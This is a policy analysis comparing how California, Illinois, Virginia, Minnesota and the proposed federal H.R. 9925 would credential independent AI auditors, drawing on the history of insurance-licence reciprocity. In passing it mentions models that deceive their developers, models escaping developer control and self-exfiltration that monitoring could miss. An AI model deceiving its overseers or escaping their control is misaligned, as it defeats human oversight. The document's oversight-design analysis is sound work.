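Designation as an IVO under SB 813 is in substance a form of accreditation. The act places no prohibitions on auditors who lack the designation, and it expressly allows developers to operate without hiring an IVO. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* therefore overstates the effect of designation when it describes the two acts together as creating a state licensing process for IVOs. The Coalition is an advocacy group that testified on the California bills. According to a California Assembly committee analysis,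 an earlier version of the bill also included an "advanced safety standard" for identifying AI systems that substantially exceed minimum requirements, but the final act omits it.

For now, an auditor would seek designation mainly for its reputation. SB 813 gives a modest advantage in court to the developer. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, no matter who did the audit. The designation would be worth more if a later law required developers to hire an IVO. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects further audit rules and has been predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026).

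### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each company must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets these criteria, whichever is later.

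The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's main safety duties. These include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and releasing a transparency report with each new model. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, but does not have to test a model.

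The act requires the auditor to work in line with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's findings.

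None of this requires a licence, registration or accreditation. The act does not specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate its competence, so in practice the developer will be the first to judge it. Under this wording, a large accounting firm could qualify by contracting specialists, and a nonprofit evaluator could qualify through its own staff if it also learned to work to auditing standards. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments, which responded to concerns from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others, clarified the auditor's qualifications.

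Nobody in Illinois can discipline a bad auditor under the act. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have the required audit done, and could presumably argue that an audit by an unfit firm does not count. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the act covers. The auditor could keep working for other clients. It would lose business only if other developers cared about its reputation, and a developer that wanted an easy audit might not care.

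Illinois's ban on financial interests is also narrower than California's rule. In California, the agency could ask whether Accenture's heavy use of Anthropic's coding product would reasonably be expected to impair its independence when it evaluates Anthropic. In Illinois, the question would be whether being a customer is a "financial interest", which the act does not define.

Illinois is stronger on access and publication. The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. Officials may ask to see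 the report itself, but the developer can redact that copy too. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, though its audit provisions give officials no right to obtain them.

New York's RAISE Act, unlike the Illinois act, does not require annual third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended RAISE Act with laws that rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

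### A licence under study in Virginia

Virginia came closer to a true licence, but legislators replaced the proposed scheme with a study. Under the bill as introduced (VPAP, *SB384*, 2026), organisations wishing to act as IVOs would have applied for a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, which runs the state government's computer systems.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gives the study to the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. An identical act, Chapter 425, came from the House. The commission must look at the risks of AI used in the state, whether anyone can measure them, what standards already exist, what other states do and what a system of verification would cost. It must consider whether a licence is feasible and which agency could manage it only if it recommends such a system. This order makes sense because a licence is hard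 to design before anyone knows what its holders should be able to measure. The act does not require the commission to consider how Virginia should treat auditors approved by other states.

The report was due on 1 November 2026, but no public version seems to have appeared by early December. Other signs are mixed. Delegate Cliff Hayes said in October that Virginia will regulate AI in 2027, according to Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill early that year. Three days after Hayes's remarks, Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, reported a finding that the state had unclear AI rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks. The original bill would have put the agency that the watchdog criticised in charge of licences. Overseeing a state's AI differs from licensing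 outside assessors, but both require staff who can tell a good risk assessment from a poor one.

### Minnesota's proposed licence

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) contains the most detailed licence in any of these texts. Introduced in March, it would have had the state's commerce commissioner license independent verification organisations (IVOs). The House had its own bill on the subject, HF 4544. SF 4636 does not seem to have become law, and Minnesota is not among the three states that the Transparency Coalition said in October had enacted measures on outside auditors in 2026.

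SF 4636 would have required each applicant to write a plan for verifying AI systems rather than take an examination. The applicant would have named the risks to be reduced, defined an acceptable level for each, proposed ways to measure it and set out what developers must do when a system fell short. The commissioner could have granted a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. But an applicant with a convincing plan for one risk and a poor plan for another would have received a licence for the first alone.

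A licence limited to specific risks fits AI evaluation better than a general one would. An organisation that is good at measuring whether a model helps with biological weapons may know little about whether a model deceives its developer, and a limited licence would show which risks it is qualified to assess. The drawback is that each organisation would define acceptable risk for itself. Two IVOs licensed by the same state for the same risk could apply different thresholds, and a developer could choose the more lenient one. The system would therefore depend heavily on how well officials judged the organisations' plans.

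Under the bill, the commissioner would have delegated licensing to an advisory council. Members had to be qualified to assess the plans, could not work for or own shares in AI companies, and could not join an AI company or an IVO for a year after leaving. Licence applicants had to show independence from "the artificial intelligence community". Taken literally, that phrase could exclude nearly everyone with the right skills. The revocation clause refers to independence from the AI "industry", which was probably the intended meaning.

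The commissioner would have had to revoke a licence on any of five grounds, though an IVO might first have had a chance to put things right:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO seriously failed to follow it;
- the IVO lost its independence;
- technical change had made its methods obsolete;
- a system it had verified caused material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent.

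The ground about obsolete methods addresses a problem that a one-off examination does not. An IVO could also have updated its methods at once by notifying the commissioner, who would then have had six months to object. The ground about harm is severe, because even a careful IVO will sometimes verify a system that later injures someone, just as a careful auditor may approve the accounts of a company that later fails.

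The licensing requirements may have been strict because of what a licence offered developers. The bill would not have required developers to seek verification, or forbidden unlicensed organisations to test AI. But if a licensed IVO had verified a system for a certain risk, and someone later sued over an injury arising from that risk, the court would have presumed that the defendant was not liable, and the injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. In California, an audit is only one piece of evidence. A credential that can help defeat an injured person's claim needs a much more reliable test of competence than one that only gets an auditor listed on a website.

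### Comparing the texts

The table compares the enacted laws with the two proposals. Much still depends on later decisions by California's agency under SB 813 and by the developers who choose auditors under Illinois's SB 315.

| Text | Status | Kind of credential | Mandatory or voluntary | Competence test | Discipline of the auditor | Out-of-state credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration required from 1 January 2029 | Registration | Mandatory for covered audits | None on entry; each audit team must have the necessary skills, and the agency may add standards | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general; complaints about accountants go to their board | Not recognised, except accountants' practice privileges |
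| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Designation as an IVO, a form of accreditation | Voluntary | Agency considers expertise, methods and independence | Suspension or loss of designation | No provision, though reports made for similar requirements may be reused |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits required from 1 January 2028 | None | Annual audit mandatory for large developers | "Demonstrated competence", judged first by the developer | None; penalties fall on the developer | No provision; recognises only federal rules |
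| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law | None | No audit duty | None | None | No provision |
| Virginia Chapters 425 and 426 | Study due 1 November 2026 | Licence under consideration | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Not among the questions set |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Introduced March 2026; apparently not enacted | Licence for named risks | Voluntary | Officials assess the applicant's plan | Revocation on five grounds | No provision |

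### Recognising a report or its author

Apart from California's exception for accountants, no text in the table lets an auditor qualify through another state's approval. Two of the texts contain clauses on avoiding duplicate work, but these do not provide reciprocity.

Section 8898.1(h) of SB 813 directs the agency to limit duplication where practicable. The agency may do so by accepting reports, assessments or audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if they also meet California's. The wording resembles the accountants' old test of substantial equivalency, which let accountants take on future work in another state. Section 8898.1(h), however, only lets California accept existing documents and gives the people who prepared them no right to do future work there.

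Accepting reports requires less trust in other states, because officials can read each report before relying on it and don't have to judge how another state chose the auditor. But they have to review every report, and reading one may not reveal whether the underlying work was sound. Accepting a report also gives them no power over the auditor who wrote it. If the auditor hid a payment from the developer, California could stop relying on the report but might have no licence or registration to revoke.

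The clause is also limited to the requirements of section 8898.1, which concern how auditors become and remain IVOs. SB 813 does not require any developer to have an audit, so there is no audit requirement for an outside report to satisfy. The clause's most likely use is in applications, where an evaluator that had already undergone an outside assessment of its independence or methods could submit that assessment instead of paying for another.

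Under the Illinois clause, the state's emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet several conditions, including requiring independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal rules, and Illinois will treat it as complying with state law to the extent that it does. If it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks the Illinois act. H.R. 9925, the bill in Congress for a single federal licence, might qualify if it passed in suitable form. The clause covers only federal rules, so California's laws cannot qualify.

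### A California auditor and an Illinois audit

Suppose an auditing firm in San Francisco registers under AB 1405 in January 2029, and a large developer in the same city asks it to carry out that year's Illinois audit. The firm can accept without permission from Illinois, but it still needs demonstrated competence, suitable specialists and no financial interest in the developer. Its California registration will not help much, because California does not test a firm's skill before registering it. If the firm were also an IVO, it could cite California's assessment of its expertise, but neither the developer nor the Illinois attorney general would have to accept that as proof.

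Even this evidence may not exist for the first audits. The Illinois duty begins on 1 January 2028. California's criteria for IVOs are due the same day, and its ban on unregistered audits takes effect a year later. Developers will therefore have to choose their first auditors without help from either state's officials.

If the developer hired a Chicago firm instead to check compliance with Illinois law, the firm probably would not need to register in California, even though its staff would spend weeks in San Francisco. AB 1405 does not define "state law", but it requires registered auditors to list the California laws under which they work, which suggests that it does not cover an audit against Illinois law alone.

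The firm's finished report would not fulfil any legal duty in California either, because neither California act requires an audit. But if the firm had followed a standard that California's agency had identified, a California court could consider the audit as evidence in a lawsuit, even though the firm was neither registered nor an IVO.

The developer might well want the firm to check its compliance with California law too. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois modelled much of its act on California's existing transparency law for frontier developers, so one team could check compliance with both and reuse most of the evidence. If the Chicago firm offered to report on California law as well, it would be selling a covered audit and would have to register.

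California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, but Illinois lets developers restrict what auditors copy, retain or take away. A firm working under both laws would need the developer's agreement to keep enough evidence to satisfy California, and would be wise to get that agreement in writing before starting work.

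## The case for state licences joined by reciprocity

Supporters of state AI laws want states to stay free to regulate AI and to coordinate where their rules overlap. For auditors, that would mean each state licensing those based there and accepting licences from states that did the same. The supporters include state legislators, attorneys general, scholars of federalism and a politically mixed group of campaigners. Many of them argued in 2025 against a proposed ban on state AI laws. Their arguments concern AI law in general, and only some apply well to auditors.

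### Acting before Congress does

Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, notes that the Congress of 2023–24 considered dozens of AI bills but enacted none that regulated the private market. Meanwhile, many states passed laws on AI in employment, housing, health care and insurance. Rubenstein sees the appeal of a single national approach, but thinks that it requires agreement on the purpose of AI policy and that the country is nowhere close to agreeing.

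In mid-2025 House Republicans included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a large budget bill. The US Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and would hold American companies back in competing with China. According to Rubenstein, 260 legislators from all fifty states signed a letter against the ban, and 40 attorneys general from both parties signed another. Civil rights groups and unions warned that the ban would remove protections against algorithmic discrimination without replacing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

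That vote is weaker support for state auditor licences than it looks. The ban would have stopped states from regulating without creating any federal rules, whereas H.R. 9925 would create a federal licence. A senator could consistently oppose the ban and vote for H.R. 9925. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) criticises the ban partly because it offered no substitute oversight, and wants federal and state governments to share the work. Neither scholar argues for leaving AI regulation to the states alone.

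The states are ahead of Congress on regulating AI auditors, but only slightly. Neither Illinois's audit duty nor California's registration rule is in force yet, so Congress could still legislate before any state-approved auditor has signed a report.

### Trying different rules for auditors

Rubenstein also argues that states can run regulatory experiments side by side. Legislators then learn sooner which rules work, for whom and at what cost, and can correct them in stages. This suits auditing, because nobody yet knows how to identify a good evaluator. California's IVO scheme relies on officials' judgement, Illinois's act relies on developers' choice, and Minnesota's bill relies on written plans. In 2026, Congress would have had to guess which of these approaches to adopt for the whole country.

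After a few years, officials could compare what audits cost under each system, how many organisations applied for licences and how often developers withheld evidence. Since a few large developers will fall under several states' laws at once, officials could also check whether two auditors examining the same developer found the same problems. They would learn much less about which system prevents disasters, because these are rare and a model that injures people in Illinois will almost certainly have been on sale in California too.

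Experimentation also requires states to do different things. Rubenstein doubts that states act as fifty independent laboratories, because interest groups work across state lines and circulate model bills. This is a fair answer to the complaint about a patchwork of rules, but it also weakens the case for state experimentation, because legislators learn little from a neighbour that has copied their own statute.

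In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to take reasonable care to avoid causing critical harm. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google opposed it, although the industry had told Congress that it supported government oversight. The bill failed, but Rubenstein counts the companies' response as a benefit of federalism, since a bill with a real chance of becoming law made them show where they stood.

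### More than one regulator

A single federal regulator can lose interest, or come to share the views of the companies it regulates. Rubenstein argues that federalism guards against this because it keeps any one institution or person from having complete control over AI's future. Federal AI policy has already reversed once, when President Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order on taking office in January 2025 and replaced it with a deregulatory programme. If new appointees let a federal licensing agency go idle, auditors everywhere would go unsupervised. But California could still enforce its own law if Illinois's attorney general stopped enforcing that state's.

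Reciprocity gives up part of this protection, because when one state licenses a bad auditor, the others have to accept the licence. State insurance regulators now face a version of this problem. Minutes in NAIC's *Producer Licensing (D) Task Force* (2026) record that an anti-fraud specialist told their national association's licensing committee in August that organised groups were getting round the controls on online licensing exams and finishing them in under 15 minutes. The specialist also said that thieves were using real agents' identities to obtain licences in further states.

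A second regulator therefore helps only if it can itself investigate and bar visiting auditors, as a host state can with accountants. If it can, reciprocity still protects the public against misconduct, though much less against a careless decision to license someone.

### Local enforcement and small states

States already run licensing boards, and their attorneys general enforce consumer law. Rubenstein argues that most AI rules fall comfortably within the states' traditional power to protect residents' health and safety. The attorneys general who opposed the 2025 ban warned that it would leave people exposed to fraud and theft involving AI. Their offices know how to pursue an auditor who lies to a client or hides a payment, even if nobody there can test a model.

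Local knowledge is a less convincing reason to license AI auditors state by state. *Insurance Agent Licensing* (Webel, 2013), a report for Congress, quotes J. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America as saying that property and casualty insurance varied too much between states, in law and in risk, to give up local licensing. An insurance agent in Florida needs to understand hurricane cover, but AI developers offer the same models in every state, and a test of whether a model can help make a weapon should give the same result in Ohio as in Oregon. Only the statutes differ, and a competent audit team can learn those of several states.

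Most small states have no officials who could judge an evaluator's methods, and would struggle to hire any. Reciprocity is probably the best answer to this objection. If Wyoming could rely on California's examination of evaluators, it would need staff only to take complaints and act on them. But Wyoming would then have little say over the standard, and California would have little reason to trust a licence from Wyoming. Insurance regulators in large states have long had the same doubt about small ones.

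### How insurance agents won partial reciprocity

Insurance is the best test of whether states can agree to accept one another's licences, because regulators have been trying to get them to do so for decades. *Producer Licensing*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), counts more than 2 million people and 236,000 firms licensed to sell insurance as "producers", the statutory term for agents and brokers. An agent who wanted clients in ten states used to face ten sets of licensing rules, and often had to send the same information in ten different formats. CIAB's *Insurance Producer Licensing from NARAB to Now* (2014), a history by a brokers' trade group that was lobbying for a national system, dates the first promise of uniform insurance rules to 1871, when the NAIC chose its first president. Two later model acts on licensing did not produce uniformity, and neither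 provided for reciprocity.

In November 1999, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a broad financial law, gave the states, the District of Columbia and five territories three years to pass either uniform or reciprocal licensing laws. Unless a majority (29 of the 56) did so, a new National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers (NARAB) would take over much of the licensing of out-of-state agents. GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 2002 that regulators pursued reciprocity first because they thought it would be easier.

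To count as reciprocal, a state had to meet four conditions:

- It had to license any agent in good standing at home who sent a request, the home-state application, proof of the home licence and a fee.
- It had to accept the home state's continuing education in place of its own.
- It could not impose other requirements that restricted agents because they lived or worked elsewhere.
- It had to offer these terms to agents from every other state that met the first three conditions.

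In early 2000 NAIC adopted the Producer Licensing Model Act to help states meet these conditions. Under the act, agents from other states don't have to take the host state's examination. The act also gives states common definitions of the work that needs a licence (selling, soliciting or negotiating insurance) and of six main lines of insurance. An agent still needs a separate licence from each state, so the system is closer to a quick form of endorsement than to the accountants' practice privilege.

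The deadline worked. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that NAIC had certified 35 states as reciprocal by the start of September 2002. The national body never came into being. The threat of losing control had achieved more in under three years than a century of promises and model laws had.

### Why some large states held out

Those 35 states left out a large part of the market. PropertyCasualty360's *Agency Licensing Reform Battle Is Far From Complete* (2002) reported CIAB's complaint that California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, which accounted for nearly 30 per cent of the market, had not acted. By March 2009 NAIC had certified 47 jurisdictions, but not California, Florida, New York or Washington State.

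GAO's *Insurance Reciprocity And Uniformity* (2009) attributed much of the states' reluctance to accept each other's licences to differences in how they checked criminal records. Only 17 states were checking applicants' fingerprints against national records. Some of them refused to accept licences from states that did not, because they believed it would weaken protection for their own residents. Their concern was reasonable, since GAO gave examples of convictions that applicants had failed to report and fingerprint checks had revealed.

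The other states may have considered the checks important, but their insurance departments generally needed a new statute before they could see the criminal databases, and some legislatures, under pressure from the industry, had refused to pass one. GAO suggested that Congress find a way to give every state access. It also found that insurance regulators had no systematic way to look up disciplinary records held by banking and securities regulators, so they could easily miss an agent's misconduct in another part of finance.

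NAIC later made its criteria stricter, and in 2011 it certified only 39 states and the District of Columbia. Texas, Georgia and Pennsylvania were among the seven states that had passed the earlier review but failed this one. CIAB's explanation is that regulators prefer their own methods and distrust other states' work, and that nothing forced them to go further once enough states had qualified. It says this is especially true of California, Florida and New York, whose insurance departments are much larger than those of smaller states. CIAB had an interest in a national system, but GAO's findings on fingerprints support its point about distrust.

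States found it even harder to align their licences for firms. They disagreed, for example, on whether each branch office needed its own licence and which documents a firm had to file. One regulator called the problem "low hanging fruit", but CIAB says large states twice blocked modest reforms. This record is discouraging for AI auditing, where an evaluator's competence depends heavily on the organisation.

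Regulators are still working on uniformity 27 years after the act. In 2026 NAIC's licensing committee asked states what they count as a "conviction", and 33 jurisdictions had replied by August. They split about evenly on whether sealed criminal records count. In July, Virginia stopped requiring applicants to disclose sealed convictions, so a state that counts them may now license a Virginia agent without learning that the agent has one.

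The insurance record suggests that states will waive their examinations for one another's licensees under enough pressure, at least in an established occupation. A state with a stricter safeguard is much less willing to give it up, and the states that refuse may be the largest.

### What duplicate licences cost

Shared software has removed much of the repeated paperwork. The National Insurance Producer Registry (NIPR), a nonprofit affiliate of NAIC, lets an agent send one online application to every state, though some states still ask for extra documents. NIPR handles about 28,000 licensing transactions a day, according to NAIC's 2026 minutes.

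States have kept their fees, which help to pay for regulation. NIPR processed $1.38 billion for states and territories in 2025, though some of that may not have been licence fees. CIAB described one brokerage whose roughly 5,000 licensed staff held 76,100 licences. Webel cites industry testimony that complying with licensing rules cost agencies an average of 3 per cent of their operating expenses, and the smallest agencies 4.3 per cent.

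AI evaluators have few staff, so licence fees would probably not burden them much. They would spend more than that on proving their competence and independence to several agencies that each wanted different evidence. A shared application form would not solve this unless states also agreed on what evidence to require.

### The national body that never opened

Brokers went back to Congress to ask for a national body that did not depend on state action. The House passed a version of the bill by 397 votes to 6 in September 2013, and President Obama signed NARAB II into law on 12 January 2015. Any agent who held a home-state licence and passed a criminal-record check could have chosen to join, and could then have sold insurance in any other state by paying that state's fee. The single national check would have dealt with the problem that had kept large states out. States would still have policed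 agents' conduct, and NAIC supported the plan.

NARAB II needs a board of eight current or former state insurance commissioners and five people from the industry, all nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The law allowed 90 days for the appointments. President Obama had nominated no one by December 2015, ABA Banking Journal (2015) reported. He had nominated ten people by July 2016, according to Insurance Journal (2016), but the Senate had not acted on any of them.

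The first Trump administration and the Biden administration then sent the Senate no names. NAIFA, which represents insurance and financial advisers, complained about this in *Nine Years and Counting* (2024). Bartlett (2024) wrote in *NARAB at 25* that the Trump administration had received a list of candidates but never began background checks or interviews. Biden officials were slowly vetting candidates, and a new administration would have to start again. In February 2025, NAIC still described the board as a future body.

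This episode supports having more than one regulator. Congress created a national body with very broad support, but it did not operate for at least nine years because its thirteen board members had not been appointed. Agents could keep working across state lines only because they still had state licences. But the episode is mainly evidence against putting a new body in charge of licensing if it has a large board that the Senate must confirm. An existing federal agency could start work without such a board.

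### The weight of California's rules

Critics of state licensing can also object that California would end up setting the rules for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, so many auditors will work there even if their own offices are elsewhere. An evaluator in Ohio would probably design its methods to meet California's requirements first.

Other legislatures already borrow from California, and Rubenstein expects more to follow it on AI safety. New York's original RAISE Act, like California's SB 1047, called for safety plans to prevent critical harm from large models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and a year later signed a milder law without the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care. Illinois used the milder law as its model, so the California governor's decision affected what Illinois required.

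Supporters of state licensing can welcome this as a way to reach a common standard without Congress. But it fits badly with their other arguments, because states that copy California are not experimenting, and people in Illinois or Wyoming cannot vote in California's elections.

Large states can also exert influence by staying out, as they did in insurance. The 1999 federal deadline counted jurisdictions regardless of their size. If Congress set a similar deadline for AI auditors, it could be met without any state where a major developer is based. Congress would do better to require the participation of the states where the largest developers have their main offices.

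### What states would have to create first

States have very few credentials worth recognising so far. Gramm-Leach-Bliley's first condition depends on the visitor holding a licence at home, but an auditor in Chicago has no Illinois licence to show. Of the credentials enacted so far, only California's IVO designation will be much evidence of competence. At least one more state would have to create a credential that requires some test of competence before reciprocity could be of much use.

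The states involved would also need to agree on what work the credential covers, as insurance regulators did when they defined lines of insurance. AI auditors might have one line for checking a developer's internal controls and, as in Minnesota's bill, others for particular dangers. An evaluator licensed to test for biological risks could then use that licence in another state, but only for that work.

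Different rules on auditors' independence could obstruct reciprocity, much as fingerprint checks did in insurance, where some regulators would not rely on states without criminal-record checks. If one state forbids auditors to take free computing from the developers they examine and another allows it, the first will not want to admit auditors from the second. California and Illinois already have different rules on auditors' ties to developers. Agreeing on a common rule would be easier now than after several states had built licences around their own.

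States would also need a shared record of disciplinary actions, like the one nursing boards use. Because there are so few auditors, the record would be cheap to run, and one state's agency could probably run it for all the states.

One state could also recognise another's credential without waiting for a full agreement. Illinois could amend its act to treat designation by California as evidence of "demonstrated competence", while leaving its attorney general free to challenge a particular auditor. Evaluators would avoid a second assessment, Illinois would benefit from the work of California's examiners, and California would not have to do anything in return. However, Illinois should review California's criteria before committing to them.

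## The case for a single federal licence

Reciprocity requires several states to create credentials and trust one another's. Under a federal licence, one office would judge the few organisations able to examine the largest developers, and its decision would apply nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted such a licence twice in the summer of 2026.

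### From the June draft to H.R. 9925

The first version was a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Within a year of enactment, each developer would have had to hire a licensed IVO to audit it twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, would have issued the licences. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft would have moved CAISI out of the government's standards institute and made it something close to a regulator.

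Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill with four co-sponsors, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The six sponsors are evenly split between the two parties. The bill keeps the draft's idea of a licence but changes who needs one, who issues it and who pays.

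| Feature | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a licensed IVO | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Licensing office | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Money for licensing | $100 million a year for 2027–29, plus fees from IVOs and developers | None authorised |
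| Start of the duty to hire an IVO | One year after enactment | One year after the office licenses the first IVO with room for a client |
| IVO whose verified models prove inadequately protected | Loses its licence | Loses its licence, unless it gave adequate warning and the developer ignored it |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

Both texts would also displace some state laws on AI developers. H.R. 9925 does so more narrowly but with no end date.

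The bill has not moved far. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action since the House had referred the bill to two committees. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee session that month and for new language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Meanwhile, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating their own AI safety bill, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

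H.R. 9925 does not seem to have passed either chamber by early December. It will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Which developers need a licensed assessor

H.R. 9925 requires a "large" developer to hire a third party once a year to audit whether it has followed its own published safety framework. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the past three years, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Most of the terms repeat Illinois's act nearly word for word, so the auditor must have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't need an official's approval.

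A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. It must retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment. The IVO has a harder job than the annual auditor because it must assess whether the developer's framework, governance and monitoring are good enough. Under the bill, that means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

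The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer also needs the annual audit, and it may hire an unlicensed firm for that. Commerce would approve the people who judge whether the biggest developers' safety promises are adequate, but not the people who check whether those promises were kept. This is somewhat reasonable, because checking compliance is closer to ordinary auditing. But the two jobs overlap in practice, as they did when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in early 2026.

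Revenue is an odd measure of how dangerous a developer is. A company counts as very large only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. A company that spent $20 billion on training but used its models only internally and sold almost nothing would not need an IVO. If its revenue was below $50 million, it would not need an annual auditor either. Yet the bill expressly directs IVOs to examine the risks of internal use.

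### Getting the licence and losing it

To obtain a licence, an organisation would submit a plan, much as in Minnesota's bill. The plan would set out:

- the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's safeguards;
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer took it;
- how its methods would keep pace with changes in the models;
- any subcontractors it would use;
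- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate "to ensure" acceptable protection in the models the applicant assessed. No applicant could meet the second condition if it were read literally, because only a model's developer can make the model safe. The Under Secretary would presumably read it as requiring methods that reliably find what is wrong with a model.

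Regulations would also have to define independence, including whether evaluators could keep accepting free use of developers' models and whether a big customer of Anthropic, such as Accenture, could assess it.

Panels of experts on particular dangers would advise on granting and revoking licences. The June draft required each applicant's plan to cover every category of catastrophic risk, which might have excluded a specialist such as SecureBio. H.R. 9925 drops that wording and lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. A large consultancy could therefore hold the licence and hire biologists for the parts that need them. This would help with the shortage of specialists, but it might leave the best evaluators working for licence holders that know less than they do.

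The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any one of six grounds. Four resemble grounds in Minnesota's bill: a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a loss of independence, and methods that technical change had made obsolete. The fifth is failure to meet the IVO's other duties under the federal bill. The sixth is that models the IVO verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable protection.

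That last ground does not require anyone to have been hurt. If the office later concluded that a verified model's safeguards had been inadequate, the IVO would lose its licence even if its work had been careful by the standards of the time. H.R. 9925 adds one defence that the June draft lacked. The IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure was due to the developer's inaction. The defence gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to pad their reports with recommendations, since a long list of warnings is more likely to include the one that later matters.

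Losing the licence would be nearly the only penalty an IVO faced. The bill forbids IVOs to misrepresent anything material in a report, but its fines apply to developers. It also makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless someone died or suffered serious physical injury and the plaintiff can show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few small nonprofits would dare to assess a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But this protection is so broad that the public would depend almost entirely on the licensing office to deal with bad work.

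### What a licensed IVO would report

An IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. If it found on 1 March that a developer's monitoring would miss a model copying itself to outside computers, it would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have until 15 March to tell the IVO what it would do about the problem, and the IVO would have a week to give its opinion of that response. By 31 March the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

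If new information overturned an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to send a supplementary report within seven days. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to suspend training or use of the model.

These rules would put evaluators in a much stronger position with developers. When Anthropic redacted METR's report in October 2026, no official had a right to see the full version. Under H.R. 9925, the Under Secretary and the federal attorney general could read everything, and the Under Secretary could review a redaction that officials thought too broad. IVOs would also have a legal right of access to the developer's records, staff and systems, which the voluntary agreements do not give them.

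State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and referrals. Those who did could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. They would first have to notify the federal attorney general, whose own case would take priority. States would therefore keep a role in enforcement against developers but have none in choosing, inspecting or disciplining the IVOs.

### Why supporters want one licence

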